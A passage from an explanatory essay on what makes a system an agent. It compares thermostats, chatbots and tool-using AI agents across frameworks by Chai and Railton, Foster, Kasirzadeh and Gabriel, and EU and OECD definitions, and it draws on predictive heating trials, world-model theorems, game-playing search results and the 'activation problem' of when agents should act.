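| Representation | Low: one temperature and the relay's position | Low: also the time, past settings and the warming rate | Medium: a great deal about the world, little about its own state | High: files, tools, contacts and its own progress |
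| Goal-directedness | Low: corrects toward one number | Low: the same, with a target that varies by the hour | Low: works toward a good reply, then stops | Medium: gets its goal from the user but forms its own subgoals† |
| Expectation | None: has no model of what its actions lead to† | Low: predicts when the room will be warm | Low: has learned which replies go with which prompts† | Medium: can compare likely results in words, which may or may not guide its choice |
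| Decision-making | Low: on or off, by threshold | Low: sets a starting time by formula | Low: can only reply | High: selects among many tools and inputs |
| Planning and self-monitoring | None: acts on the present reading | Low: schedules one action a few hours ahead | Low: can write a plan but not carry it out | High: makes plans, carries them out and assesses the results† |
| Learning | None: its thresholds never change† | Medium: corrects the warming rate when a prediction fails | Low: adjusts only within a conversation† | Medium: adjusts during a task and can keep notes, but its parameters stay fixed |
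| Autonomy | Low: needs nobody, but has few abilities to use | Medium: also sets part of its own schedule | Low: only reacts to prompts† | Medium: takes many steps unprompted, within the request and its permissions† |

The agent ranks first or ties for first in every row, but the other three have no consistent order. The chatbot represents far more than the learning thermostat, yet it keeps nothing of what it learns and acts only when somebody writes to it. Anyone placing both on a single scale would have to decide how much knowledge makes up for those limits.

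Some of these ratings depend on how the abilities are defined. The thermostat gets "low" for decision-making because Chai and Railton allow selection by criteria other than expected value, and a threshold is a criterion. If a decision required comparing expected results, the rating would be "none". The autonomy row is the easiest to dispute. *Towards Agentic AI Governance* (2026) quotes Russell and Norvig's standard AI textbook, in which a system lacks autonomy to the extent that it relies on its designer's knowledge instead of its own perception and learning. By that definition, the plain thermostat has almost no autonomy, however long it runs unattended, while the learning thermostat gains some when it starts the heating at a time nobody programmed.

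### Executing a policy and generating one

Ian Foster, a computer scientist at Argonne National Laboratory and the University of Chicago, also describes agents by a set of properties, but he thinks one difference matters most: "a process executes a program; an agent pursues a goal" (*Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science*, 2026). A process is the unit in which an operating system runs a program. Foster's agents persist over time, act on their own initiative, pursue goals and work in surroundings that nobody could fully specify in advance. He admits that older systems have some or all of these properties.

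Foster's main example is a Kubernetes operator. Kubernetes is software that runs programs across large groups of computers, and an operator is a program that keeps part of that system in the state its engineers asked for. If they asked for five running copies of a database and one crashes, the operator detects that only four are running and starts another. This is the same loop as a thermostat's, with five as the setpoint and four as the reading. The operator can run for months without help, but in Foster's terms it only executes a policy, because a developer specified the correction for each kind of gap in advance.

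An agent generates a plan. No plan for sending the tax documents existed before the user asked, and nobody had listed checking recent mail as a possible step. Foster knows that the model inside such an agent is a fixed function while it runs. For him, the difference is that the tax agent's designers didn't have to list the relevant behaviours or describe how each action would change the state of the task. He doesn't use unexpected behaviour as the criterion, because he grants that a program trained by reinforcement learning can also surprise its designers.

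Foster treats this as a continuum with four steps, which can be illustrated with home heating. A timer that runs the heater from six to eight follows a fixed procedure. A thermostat with a dial has a parameterised policy, because the owner can change a number but not the rule. A planner uses a model supplied by its engineers to work out when to start heating. An agent, at the far end, would be given the instruction "keep the flat comfortable and the bill under €80", and might look up the forecast and the electricity tariff and ask when people will be home. Each step moves more of the decision from design time to run time. Foster reserves the word "agency" for the far end, whereas Chai and Railton would already find some in the vacuum cleaner.

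One might object that computers have made plans for decades. Remote Agent, which Foster himself mentions, planned a spacecraft's activities in response to goals and changing conditions a quarter of a century ago. Foster replies that engineers first had to give such planners a formal model of the possible states, actions and effects, and the hard part was searching that model for a plan. The tax agent has to work out parts of the model while acting, such as what a tool does, which observations matter and whether it can undo a step. This seems right about typical cases, but it makes the difference a matter of how much of the model the designers supplied.

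The distinction affects testing. Engineers can inspect the operator's policy before anyone uses it, however complicated it is. With the tax agent, they can inspect only the generator in advance, because the policy for this particular errand doesn't exist yet. IntentOS, the experimental Linux kernel that stores a model's plans, partly makes up for this by checking each generated plan before running it.

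Foster's working definition of an agent has four parts, written (*G*, Π, *M*, *E*): a goal, a policy generator, a memory, and an interface through which the agent observes and acts. A language model by itself does not qualify because it has no lasting memory and no goal that persists between interactions. The Kubernetes operator does not meet the policy generator condition. Foster deliberately leaves authority out of the definition. The tax agent may be able to delete a folder without having the user's permission, and permission is a relation between the agent and the user rather than one of the agent's abilities.

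### What other lists add

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, use four dimensions: autonomy, efficacy, goal complexity and generality. They rate each from 0 to 5, and they adapted the autonomy scale from the levels engineers use for driverless cars. Two of the dimensions, generality and efficacy, have no counterpart on Chai and Railton's list. Generality is the range of tasks a system can handle. Efficacy is how much it can change its environment, adjusted for how consequential that environment is, so it depends partly on where people deploy the system. The same model gets a different profile when a developer connects it to a browser. In August 2026, *Nature* published *Agentic profiles for effective AI governance*, a framework with the same four dimensions.

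Ngo (2020), in *AGI safety from first principles*, names six traits. Planning, flexibility and consequentialism, which means choosing plans by the value of their outcomes, overlap with Chai and Railton's abilities. The other three are self-awareness, scale and coherence. A self-aware system understands that it is part of the world it acts on. A system has greater scale when it takes into account effects that are farther away or further in the future. Coherence means that the whole system works toward one plan. This trait is useful to consider when an agentic operating system splits a request among several agents, because each agent might plan well while their plans conflict.

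*Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* sets out named levels for each of its three abilities. A system's model of outcomes, for example, can consist of associations, interventions or counterfactuals. The paper places a language model at the first level because it has learned which responses go with which prompts. A self-driving car is at the second because it models how steering changes its position. A person is at the third because people can also imagine what would have happened if they had turned the other way.

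### Autonomy and adaptiveness in official definitions

Governments have mostly defined AI systems rather than agents, but their definitions use two of the words on these lists. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, defines an AI system as a machine-based system that infers from its input how to generate outputs such as predictions, recommendations or decisions. It adds that AI systems vary in their autonomy and in their adaptiveness after deployment. The EU's AI Act uses nearly the same wording.

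The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) define autonomy as some independence from human involvement. An AI system must have it, but the requirement is easy to meet, since even a system that needs a person to enter its input qualifies if it then produces the output by itself. Adaptiveness means learning that changes the system's behaviour during use. It is optional, so a model whose parameters never change after training can still be an AI system.

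A thermostat meets the autonomy requirement but falls outside the definition, because the Act also requires inference and one of its recitals excludes systems that run only on rules written by people. The guidelines don't mention thermostats, but the three-line rule is a clear example of what they exclude. The learning thermostat is harder to classify. The guidelines exclude very simple prediction, such as using last week's average temperature to predict tomorrow's, but count as AI a system that estimates energy consumption by finding complex patterns in meter readings, weather forecasts and people's habits. A thermostat that averages past settings would probably fall outside the definition, while one with a trained neural network might not.

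This boundary has little to do with agency. The guidelines exclude a chess program that searches ahead using evaluation rules written by people, but include a spam filter that learned from labelled emails. The chess program scores higher on Chai and Railton's list because it compares the expected results of its moves and chooses among them. The guidelines also aren't entirely consistent, since they elsewhere list search methods among the techniques that make something AI. They are not binding, and the EU's Court of Justice makes the final decision.

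The OECD's working paper *The agentic AI landscape and its conceptual foundations* (February 2026) compares definitions of AI agents from 18 sources. PPC Land's *OECD maps what agentic AI actually is* reports that all 18 refer to objectives and outputs, most refer to autonomy, and many, but not all, refer to adaptiveness. In August 2026, CNIL, the French data protection authority, still found no universally accepted definition (*Agentic AI*). The OECD's *What agentic AI is and does* suggests that future typologies could distinguish systems by autonomy, adaptiveness, domain and scale of impact, which would be another set of profiles.

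### Which abilities are essential

A list of seven abilities doesn't specify which of them a system can lack and still be an agent. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) finds that researchers still disagree about this. The lists also differ because people made them for different purposes. Foster wants better abstractions for software, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel want to help regulators, and Alan Chan and colleagues chose four traits in 2023 because those traits make harm more likely.

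One response is to set entry requirements and grade only the systems that meet them. In *The Term 'Agent' Has Been Diluted Beyond Utility and Requires Redefinition*, Bent (2025) requires an agent to have a measurable and lasting effect on its environment, pursue goals through multi-step planning, and maintain some representation of its environment's state from one interaction to the next. Bent then grades agents on five dimensions, including learning and "temporal coherence", or consistent operation over time. A plain thermostat fails the second requirement because it doesn't plan. A robot vacuum meets all three requirements and gets a middling grade for autonomy and a very low one for learning.

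The three requirements are clearly stated but harder to apply. Bent excludes old-fashioned expert systems, which draw conclusions from rules supplied by human experts, partly because these systems can't learn. But learning isn't one of the requirements, and the vacuum in Bent's example can't improve with experience either. Bent also says that language models with tools may qualify, depending on their design.

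Chai and Railton could give a better answer by pointing to how the abilities on their list depend on one another. Expectation needs representation and goal-directedness, and learning needs expectation, so a system without representation and goal-directedness can't have much of the rest. A thermometer represents the temperature but has no goal. A thermostat has a trace of both abilities, which puts it at the lower edge of agency, about where Dennett and Orseau's group also put it. Chai and Railton use only the first six abilities to identify systems with some agency, which makes autonomy a measure of how independently a system uses the others.

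Other graded accounts also have a lower limit. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel say that something without a goal, or without any influence on its environment, is not an agent. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* calls agency a spectrum but excludes the thermostat because it can't adapt. A scale can consistently have a lower limit, but these limits differ, and we can't determine from the scale alone which is right. Someone who thinks agency requires adaptation could accept every profile in the table and still deny that the first column describes an agent.

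### Scores and differences in kind

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel rate four systems but don't add up each system's scores. The totals would be 14 out of 20 for a Waymo driverless car, 13 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools, 10 for ChatGPT-3.5 and 7 for AlphaGo. Adding them would be misleading, because the car and Claude get almost equal totals although the car can't write an email and Claude can't drive through traffic. Even a single score can mislead. Under their rules for efficacy, a system with a minor impact on a physical environment gets a 3. A thermostat would therefore get the same efficacy score as Claude with tools, because the heater warms a real room while Claude acts mainly through a screen.

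Jego (2026) makes a similar complaint about legal definitions in *Mind the Gap*, which compares eleven regulatory instruments and industry frameworks. He faults the definitions for treating autonomy as a single quantity and for conflating what a model can do with the design of the system around it. A chatbot and an agent may contain the same model but differ in the loop, the tools and the memory.

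Chai and Railton can accept all this, because they propose profiles to avoid ranking agents on one scale. Their reply doesn't help if the difference in kind is hidden inside one of the dimensions. Wissuchek and Zschech (2025), in *Exploring Agentic Artificial Intelligence Systems*, show how that can happen. They borrow Barandiaran and colleagues' condition of "normativity", that an agent must have norms of its own, which was the main obstacle to calling systems based on large models agents. But they require only that specific goals guide the system's behaviour, and they find that these systems meet this weaker condition even though users set the goals.

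Abilities that vary by degree can still differ in kind. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* puts its steps in order, but a system can't move from associations to interventions just by collecting more associations. Records might show that heaters usually run when rooms are cold, but no number of such records would be enough to establish that switching on a heater warms a room. Foster's continuum likewise ends in a region where engineers can no longer inspect the policy in advance. A good profile would mark such thresholds instead of spacing all its levels evenly.

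The own-aims view is a harder case. A bacterium and a small cleaning robot might get the same rating for all seven abilities, although the bacterium dies if it keeps failing and the robot only leaves some dust. Chai and Railton note that people still specify most AI systems' end goals, but their list has no separate entry for where a goal comes from or whether the system has anything at stake in it. One could add an eighth dimension for this, much as Dung's account grades how far a system develops goals its designer didn't intend. The extra dimension may not help predict what the robot will do next, but it would matter to someone who wants to know whether the robot has anything at stake.

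## What planning, choice and adaptation add to a system that only responds

People usually cite planning, choice and adaptation to explain why the tax agent is more than a thermostat, but the four views value these abilities very differently. On the feedback view, a planner is a better thermostat. It still closes a gap, but a predicted one, just as Rosenblueth and colleagues' cat runs to where the mouse will be. Foster, by contrast, sees a difference in kind between executing a policy and generating one. On the adaptation view, planning isn't enough, because a planner with the wrong model can fail as persistently as a thermostat with the wrong rule. On the own-aims view, an engineer could add all three abilities to a thermostat without giving it any aims of its own.

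Researchers can measure what planning, choice and adaptation each let a system do by comparing systems that have the ability with systems that lack it. These measurements won't resolve the part of this disagreement that is about what deserves the name "agent".

### Heating a house before it gets cold

A thermostat acts on an error that already exists, so it can't warm a room before the room is too cold. Suppose a family wants 18 °C overnight and 20 °C from six in the morning, and heats the house with a heat pump and a backup electric heater. The heat pump delivers two or three units of heat for each unit of electricity, and the backup heater delivers one. If the setpoint jumps at six, the heat pump may not keep up, and the backup heater would then come on. A controller that predicts the jump can start earlier and use the heat pump alone.

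Pergantis, Priyadarshan and colleagues (2024), in *Field demonstration of predictive heating control for an all-electric house*, tested model predictive control in an occupied 1920s house in Indiana. Every hour, the controller takes the indoor temperature and the weather forecast and uses a simple thermal model of the house to predict the effects of different heating schedules over the next 24 hours. It picks the schedule with the lowest combined measure of electricity cost and discomfort, carries out only the first hour of it, measures the result and plans again. Compared with ordinary thermostat control, it cut daily heating energy by 19% (95% confidence interval 13 to 24%), and the strongest stage of backup heat came on 83% less often.

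The planner sent the thermostat a new setpoint every hour, and the thermostat's own loop kept the house at that temperature. This fits the feedback view rather well, since the planner was a slower loop that set the target for a faster one.

Some of the saving had little to do with foresight. *Comparative Field Deployment of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Model Predictive Control* (Mulayim, Pergantis and colleagues, 2025) analysed data from the same house and found a similar saving for the planner, 18.1%. But the planner also kept the house cooler, at 19.1 °C on average instead of 19.9 °C, which the family could have done by turning down the thermostat. At equal differences between indoor and outdoor temperature, the saving was 11.3%, which is the better estimate of what planning added.

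Larger savings reported in other trials may be overstated. Pergantis and colleagues reviewed 12 earlier trials in homes and found average savings of about 15% where researchers controlled a whole building and compared it with a measured baseline, but 36% where they controlled only some of the rooms. Khabbazi and Kircher (2026), in *Small HVAC Control Demonstrations in Larger Buildings Often Overestimate Savings*, explain how such a difference can arise. In their simulation, a planner controls a quarter of a building and seems to save 18% there, or $1.83 over five cold days. But heat flows into that cooler quarter from the rest of the building, where heating costs rise by $1.21. The true saving is $0.62, about 1.5% of the whole bill.

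### What distant goals require

The engineers in Indiana gave their planner a model of the house. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that, under certain assumptions, a system cannot learn to reach distant goals without a model of its environment.

In their setting, an agent receives a goal and picks one action at a time. A goal is a sequence of sub-goals, and its depth is the number of sub-goals. Goals can also be either-or, as in the example of a maintenance robot that must either repair a machine through a series of steps or find an engineer and report the fault. The agent's failure rate, δ, measures how far it falls short of the best possible agent. If δ is 0.1, the agent achieves every goal up to depth *n* with at least 90% of the best possible probability. So if the best possible agent would succeed half the time, this one succeeds at least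 45% of the time.

Richens and colleagues show that the behaviour of such an agent reveals the transition probabilities of its environment, the chance that a given action in a given situation leads to a given next situation. Their proof uses the agent's choices to measure these probabilities. For example, the mouse on the icy floor lands on the right with probability 0.75 when it heads right. Suppose an ideal mouse will head right from the middle square ten times, but must first press one of two levers. One lever earns cheese if the mouse lands on the right at most *r* times, and the other if it lands there more than *r* times.

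When *r* is 7, "more than 7" is the better bet, with a 53% chance, but when *r* is 8, "at most 8" is better, with a 76% chance. An observer who sees the mouse switch levers at 8 can infer from its behavior alone that it lands on the right about 8 times in 10. With 100 attempts, the mouse would switch at 75, and the estimate would be exact.

An agent that makes some mistakes will switch at a slightly wrong place, so the estimate has an error. If *P* is the true transition probability, the error is at most

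√( 2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ)) )

For *P* = 0.5, a failure rate of 0.1 and goals up to depth 11, the numerator is 2 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.5 and the denominator is 10 × 0.9 = 9. The largest possible error is the square root of 0.5/9, or about 0.24. With goals up to depth 101, the denominator is 90 and the largest possible error falls to about 0.07.

Greater depth can make up for unreliability. An agent that achieves only a tenth of what is possible (a failure rate of 0.9) would give the same bound of 0.07 if it did so for goals up to depth 901. But an agent can meet the standard without knowing about rare events. If an action has a particular result only 1% of the time, the bound at depth 101 is about 1.5 percentage points, so the agent could treat that result as impossible.

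In a companion theorem about agents that aim only at the next step, Richens and colleagues prove that nobody can learn anything about the size of the transition probabilities from such an agent's behaviour, even if the agent is perfect. To reach a state in one step, the agent only has to pick the action most likely to lead there, so it makes the same choice whether two actions have a 90% and an 80% chance of success or a 2% and a 1% chance. Similarly, the thermostat's three-line rule would suit a room that gains one degree an hour as well as one that gains five, so nobody could work out the warming rate by studying the rule.

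The proof assumes an environment with a finite number of states, fixed probabilities and at least two actions. The agent must observe the full state and must not act at random, and every state must be reachable from every other. An office computer violates several of these assumptions. For example, the tax agent can't observe the accountant's inbox, and after sending an email it can't return to the state before it sent it.

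Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, removed two of the assumptions in February 2026. His version covers agents that act partly at random, provided that δ is below 0.5. At 0.5, an agent could toss a coin between the two levers every time and reveal nothing. The price of allowing randomness is a looser bound, as the following values for *P* = 0.5 and δ = 0.1 show:

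| Goals up to depth | Largest error, agent that never acts at random | Largest error, agent that may act at random |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | 0.24 | 0.59 |
| 101 | 0.07 | 0.12 |
| 1,001 | 0.02 | 0.03 |

The same bound holds when the agent can't observe the full state, even if every state looks the same to it. Cifuentes finds this counterintuitive, but explains that the goals in the proof have no time limit, so the agent needs its knowledge only to choose a lever. After that, it can do as well as possible by moving at random until the right situation comes up. The goals also refer to the true states, so the agent can achieve one without knowing it. Cifuentes suspects that the result might fail if slowness were penalized, or that agents might not need the true probabilities if goals referred only to what they can observe. He also showed that much simpler either-or goals, with just two alternatives,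 are enough to recover the probabilities.

The theorem's assumptions may matter less in practice than they seem to. Richens and colleagues trained agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so the theorem gave no useful bound. The researchers' method still recovered the environment's transition probabilities with a small average error, which shrank as the agents learned to handle longer goals.

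An older theorem reached a similar conclusion on much weaker grounds. In 1970 Roger Conant and W. Ross Ashby, two cyberneticists, argued that every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system, which would make the thermostat a model of the room. Richens and colleagues object that the proof shows only that a regulator that makes its surroundings as predictable as possible must respond to each state in a fixed way. Conant and Ashby counted that fixed response as a model, but a device that does the same thing in every state also responds in a fixed way without modeling anything.

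The newer theorem shows that an agent's policy contains the information in a world model, but not that the agent uses this information to plan. A system could have learned the right reaction to every situation and goal without planning, and an observer could still extract the probabilities from those reactions. Studies of board games come closer to testing whether planning itself makes a difference.

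### Go and chess with and without search

*Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2017) describes AlphaGo Zero, a DeepMind program that learned Go only by playing against itself. Its neural network takes a board position and returns a probability for each possible move and an estimate of who will win. Before each move, the program searches by following a promising line of play to a new position, evaluating that position with the network, and updating the average value of every move along the way. After many repetitions, it favours the move it has explored most.

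Silver and colleagues also let the network play without search, choosing the move it rated most probable. On the Elo scale of playing strength, where a 200-point lead means winning about 75% of games, the network alone was rated 3,055 and the full program 5,185. With that gap, the network alone would almost never beat the full program. Both players used the same network, so the difference came entirely from looking ahead.

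But 3,055 is also a high rating for a system that only reacts. AlphaGo Fan, which planned using search and beat the European champion, a professional, in 2015, was rated 3,144. Two years later, a single pass through a network was almost as good.

*Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (2024) describes a 270-million-parameter chess network that reached a rating of 2,895 against people in fast online games, which is grandmaster level, without explicit search during play. *Stop Regressing* (2024) reports that a different training method closed the gap on chess puzzles between a network of this kind and AlphaZero, a successor to AlphaGo Zero, running 400 simulations.

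*Why has advanced commercial HVAC control not yet achieved its promise?* (2024) describes a 31-day trial at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in which predictive control cut the energy use of heating and cooling equipment by about 40%. The laboratory's engineers later programmed simple schedules that imitated the predictive controller by adjusting the supply air according to the outdoor temperature. One of the researchers reported that savings depend more on how bad the old controls were than on how well the predictive controller performs.

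These cases are good evidence that reacting can replace planning once the planning has been done. AlphaGo Zero's network learned by imitating the results of its own searches. The chess network learned from Stockfish, a search-based chess engine that evaluated 15 billion moves over the equivalent of 8,864 days of computing. The engineers copied a planner after watching it for a month. IntentOS similarly stores a model's plan and runs it again later.

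A stored reaction takes less computation and time than a plan, but it works only while conditions resemble those in which the planner worked. If electricity prices began to change every hour, a schedule based on outdoor temperature would not change, whereas a planner could take the new prices into account the same day.

### Choosing between actions

A system can choose without planning. The chess network learned to estimate the value of each legal move, so it can play the move with the highest estimated value without working out the moves that might follow. The thermostat has two possible actions, but it never compares them because its rule assigns one to each temperature.

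Comparing actions lets a system rank them, so it can choose the next best when the best is unavailable. A system that has learned only "in this situation, do this" has no second option. If the mail server rejects the tax agent's email, for example, the agent needs some way to choose the best of its several other routes.

A system that compares actions can also balance several aims, while a plain thermostat only holds one temperature. The heating planner in Mulayim and colleagues' comparison weighed three factors: electricity at 15 cents per kilowatt-hour, a charge of 80 cents per kilowatt of the day's peak demand, and a penalty for each degree and hour away from the preferred temperature. On one cold day it used 85 kilowatt-hours and turned on the backup heater once, while ordinary control on a similar day used 92.9 kilowatt-hours and turned it on three times.

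The planner compared the options, but people had made most of the judgements behind its choices, including how much comfort was worth. Every 12 hours, the planner looked for the lowest discomfort price at which its model predicted that fewer than 10% of people would be dissatisfied. It then multiplied that price by 1.1 during the day and 0.2 at night, factors the researchers had tuned by hand.

Richens and colleagues' theorem about one-step goals suggests that choice by itself requires little. An agent that cares only about the next step needs only to rank its options correctly. When goals are further away, the correct ranking depends on what each action makes possible later, so choosing well begins to require a world model.

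### Learning that the world has changed

Planning doesn't guarantee adaptation. If the heater were reversed so that it cooled the house, a planner still using a model in which heating warms the house would measure a colder house each hour and schedule more heating. It would re-plan every hour but never revise that model, so on the adaptation view it is no better than the thermostat.

Mulayim and colleagues tested a controller that revises its model. They ran it for a month in the winter of 2025, in the Indiana house where the fixed planner had run two years earlier. Like the fixed planner, it planned 24 hours ahead, but every midnight it compared its predicted temperatures with the actual ones and adjusted its model to reduce the error. It also adjusted the weight it gave to comfort.

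| | Ordinary thermostat control | Planner with a fixed model | Planner that keeps learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average indoor temperature | 19.9 °C | 19.1 °C | 18.3 °C |
| Energy saved | – | 18.1% | 20.9% |
| Energy saved, allowing for the cooler house | – | 11.3% | 8.0% |
| Predicted share of people dissatisfied | 7.3% | 9.9% | 13.5% |

The differences in energy savings between the two planners were not statistically significant. The learning planner kept the house so cold at first that the residents complained on the second day. By then it had already begun to give more weight to comfort, a useful adaptation, but the residents complained twice more later in the month. Some of what it learned was also wrong, and by the end its model implied that sunshine cools the house. Mulayim and colleagues suspect that the planner never varied its actions enough to learn their effects well, and that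 the thermostat often didn't carry out the heating the planner had chosen.

This is weak evidence against adaptation, because nothing important about the house changed during the month, and the two planners ran in different winters and weighted discomfort differently. The clearest benefit of learning was reduced labour. The researchers estimate that setting up the controller in another house would take about two days of control work for the learning planner and five for the fixed one. In this trial, learning mainly replaced engineers' work, which fits Foster's idea that agency moves decisions from design time to run time.

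There is also a theoretical reason to think that adaptation is harder than planning. Richens and colleagues compare their theorem with an earlier result by Richens and Everitt, who showed that an agent able to adapt to a wide enough range of changes in its environment must have learned a causal model, meaning a model of what causes what. Handling new goals requires less causal knowledge. Suppose the temperatures in a hall and a bedroom always rise and fall together. An agent given new target temperatures only has to predict the pair. If somebody installs a separate heater in the bedroom, the agent also has to know whether the bedroom has been warming the hall or the hall the bedroom.

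### The world as its own model

The roboticist Rodney Brooks argued in *Intelligence without Representation* (1991) that the world is its own best model. A system that keeps sensing and acting doesn't need an internal copy of its surroundings, because it can check them directly. The thermostat deals with an open window this way. Brooks thought that all intelligent behaviour could emerge from such loops of perception and action. Richens and colleagues grant that the success of later systems has largely supported his view, since many capable ones learned without anyone building a world model into them.

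Language models can help test this idea because the same model can either answer once or work in a loop, as the tax agent does. When the model answers only once, developers treat it as a "stateless function" that turns a prompt into a completion, according to *Beyond Pass@k* (2026).

In *MuninAI* (2026), the language model Qwen3.8-27B answered 38.7% of 199 questions correctly from memory and 87.4% when it worked in a loop with tools. An older model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, improved from 33.7% to about 87%. *MuninAI* attributes the improvement to the information the models could read before answering. This supports Brooks, since looking something up worked much better than relying on a stored version of it.

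*LogDx-CI* (2026) found that follow-up tool calls helped a model diagnose software failures most when the log extract it started with lacked important information. With a poor extract, the model's score rose from 0.349 for a single answer to 0.735 when it could make follow-up calls. With a good summary, it rose only from 0.664 to 0.749.

Other results are harder to interpret. On a standard exam in office software, GPT-5.5 scored 68.8% as a coding agent, 32.6 percentage points more than when it answered in a single turn. But *Can Frontier LLMs Pass a Standardized Office Proficiency Exam?* (2026) notes that the agent also had more tools, had more chances to repair its work and ran within a different program. In *Exploring the Agentic Frontier of Verilog Code Generation* (2026), most models wrote worse chip-design code in a tool loop than when they answered directly. The loop required them to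 find files and submit their work through typed commands, which gave them new ways to fail.

Most of these experiments compare a model that can look at its surroundings with one that can't, so they mainly measure the value of feedback, and none of them isolates planning. A better test would give the same model the same documents, tools and number of calls in both conditions, and vary only whether it could draft a plan and revise it.

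Brooks's approach works best when a system can look before it commits to an action. The tax agent doesn't need to remember what a folder contains, because it can open the folder. But if it sends a bank statement to the wrong person, it can observe the result only after the statement has gone. When nobody can undo an action, the agent needs to predict the result before it acts.

Richens and colleagues' theorem implies that an agent that becomes good enough at reaching distant goals will have acquired the information in a world model. Brooks may still be right that engineers don't have to build one into a capable agent.

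### What would settle the dispute

The remaining disagreement is whether systems that seem only to react are using a world model or have just stored many good reactions. Language models are a difficult case because, as Zhu (2026) points out in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, learning to predict text can train them both to choose actions and to predict the results. For example, "The email bounced, so she sent a link" is practice in choosing an action, and "the attachment was too large, so the email bounced" is practice in predicting a result. We can't tell from a model's output which kind of knowledge produced a given step.

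An experiment could distinguish planning from a collection of stored reactions. Researchers would train a network by reward alone, without search or examples from any planner. They would then give it new goals that take many steps to reach and describe changes to the rules of its environment. A network with only stored reactions should do badly, because it would have learned none for these cases. If the network did as well as a planner with the same information, the researchers could look inside it for states that predict the result of each action. They could then alter one of these predictions and see whether the network's choice changed.

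Suppose the network avoided an action once the altered prediction made that action look useless for its goal, but still took the action when pursuing a different goal. That would be strong evidence that it plans, even though nobody wrote a planning procedure for it. Whether a system is a planner or a mere responder would then depend on what happens inside it, and a system that never searches could count as a planner. If altering the predictions made no difference, although an observer could still extract accurate transition probabilities from the network's behaviour, then the network would contain a model without using it. In that case, Brooks would have been right about how such systems work, and even a very capable one could fairly be described as a better thermostat.

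## Whether today's AI agents act independently or only respond for longer

The tax agent does nothing until the user types a request. A sceptic can therefore describe the whole errand as a response that takes ten minutes and dozens of tool calls. People who think the agent acts independently agree that the request starts the errand but point out that it doesn't determine what follows. The same request would have led to different steps if the user's contacts had included only one accountant and the mail server had accepted the attachments.

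We can't explain the agent's steps one at a time, because what it does about a tool result depends on an aim that it carries from one step to the next. This holds even if, as a sceptic can argue, every tool result is a new input and the errand is a chain of short responses, each of which brings about the next input. When the mail server rejects the message as too large, the tax agent compresses the folder and tries again. If the user had asked it to find out how large an attachment the server accepts, the same rejection would have answered her question, and the agent would have reported it and stopped.

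The sceptic still has a point, because somebody or something else decides when the agent works. That alone is weak evidence of mere responsiveness, since a firefighter also waits for an alarm. But a firefighter can also decide to act without one, for example after noticing smoke on a day off.

### The question before the task

In *When Intelligence Becomes Agency*, Dias Ferreira (2026) builds a theory around the difference between acting independently and responding for longer. He observes that current agents typically start in response to a request, event, command, schedule or tool result, though they may then do long and sophisticated work. They mainly work out what to do and how to do it. He calls the earlier question of whether to act, ask, remind, wait or deliberately leave the matter alone the "activation problem".

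His example is a personal agent that notices three things almost at once. A computer system at the user's workplace sends an urgent warning, relatives write several messages about a school event, and a health alert goes off because the user hasn't moved for hours. The agent fails if it notices all three but interrupts the user for each one. It should raise the warning first, hold the health alert until a pause and summarise the messages later. If the messages said a child was on the way to hospital, they would come first, and the warning could wait or go to a colleague. The signals themselves don't determine this order.

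Dias Ferreira wants the agent to weigh each event against its own commitments and permissions, the risks and the user's situation, rather than apply a rule that picks out a category in advance, such as "notify me about every email from the school". The same email can then be trivial one day and urgent the next. He calls this "affective-conative inference", from older terms for valuing and striving, though he doesn't claim that the system feels anything.

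Appraisal is one of five elements that Dias Ferreira requires of any agent, along with perception, intent, constraint and feedback. A system that entirely lacks one of them isn't an agent. "A thermostat reacts, a script executes", he writes, and neither is enough. The thermostat perceives the temperature, and we could generously call the setpoint its intent. But it can't appraise whether a cold room matters, so it heats an empty house just as it would heat a nursery. Its feedback also falls short, because it only moves a relay, while Dias Ferreira expects feedback to revise the other four elements in light of what happens. He credits Rosenblueth and his co-authors with showing how a machine can pursue a target, but objects that feedback doesn't explain which of several targets should become active, or whether the machine should act on any of them.

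The tax agent fares better, because a system that acts only when told can still meet Dias Ferreira's minimum, and the agent does some weighing during the errand, for example when it considers whether to ask about the two accountants. On this theory, a triggered system can therefore be an agent, contrary to the sceptic's conclusion, though the sceptic is right that current agents lack something important. Dias Ferreira reports no experiments. The line between rules and appraisal may also be less sharp than he suggests, because a long enough list of rules could imitate appraisal in any set of cases we tested.

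### Agents that never stop running

A developer can try to solve the activation problem by having a program call a model every half hour, give it the latest messages and calendar entries, and ask whether anything needs doing. The user can then get a reminder about a tax deadline without having typed anything. But a timer, or in other designs an arriving email, still triggers each call, a person wrote the standing instruction, and the model computes nothing between calls.

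Continuous running is poor evidence of independence, since a thermostat also runs all day without anyone asking. What happens between the trigger and the action is better evidence. If a model's standing instruction is "when an invoice arrives, draft a payment", the person who wrote it has already decided when to act. If the same model is instead told to "look after my tax affairs" and is started by a timer, it has to decide for itself whether anything is due.

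A simple test could show whether the agent judges an email's importance or follows a fixed rule. Researchers would send it the same email in two situations. The email says that a bank statement is ready. In one situation, the user's tax return is due tomorrow and lacks that statement. In the other, the accountant filed the return last week. A fixed rule about bank statements would produce the same reaction both times, whereas an agent that judges the email's importance should alert the user only in the first case.

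An agent can decide when to act and still be under someone's authority. Dias Ferreira calls an agent autonomous only if nobody holds a mandate over it. A mandate authorises the agent to act on a person's behalf, and that person can revoke it. By this standard, a game program that learns by playing against itself is autonomous, while a coding agent that finishes a task for a developer is "delegated". An assistant that monitors its user's affairs all day would still be delegated, however well it judged when to speak up.

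### How hard models work at a goal

Once somebody has set a goal, researchers can measure how fully a model pursues it. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, define goal-directedness as a model's tendency to use its available resources and abilities to achieve a given goal. Their formula separates a lack of ability from a failure to use it:

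goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) / (best result its abilities allow − random result)

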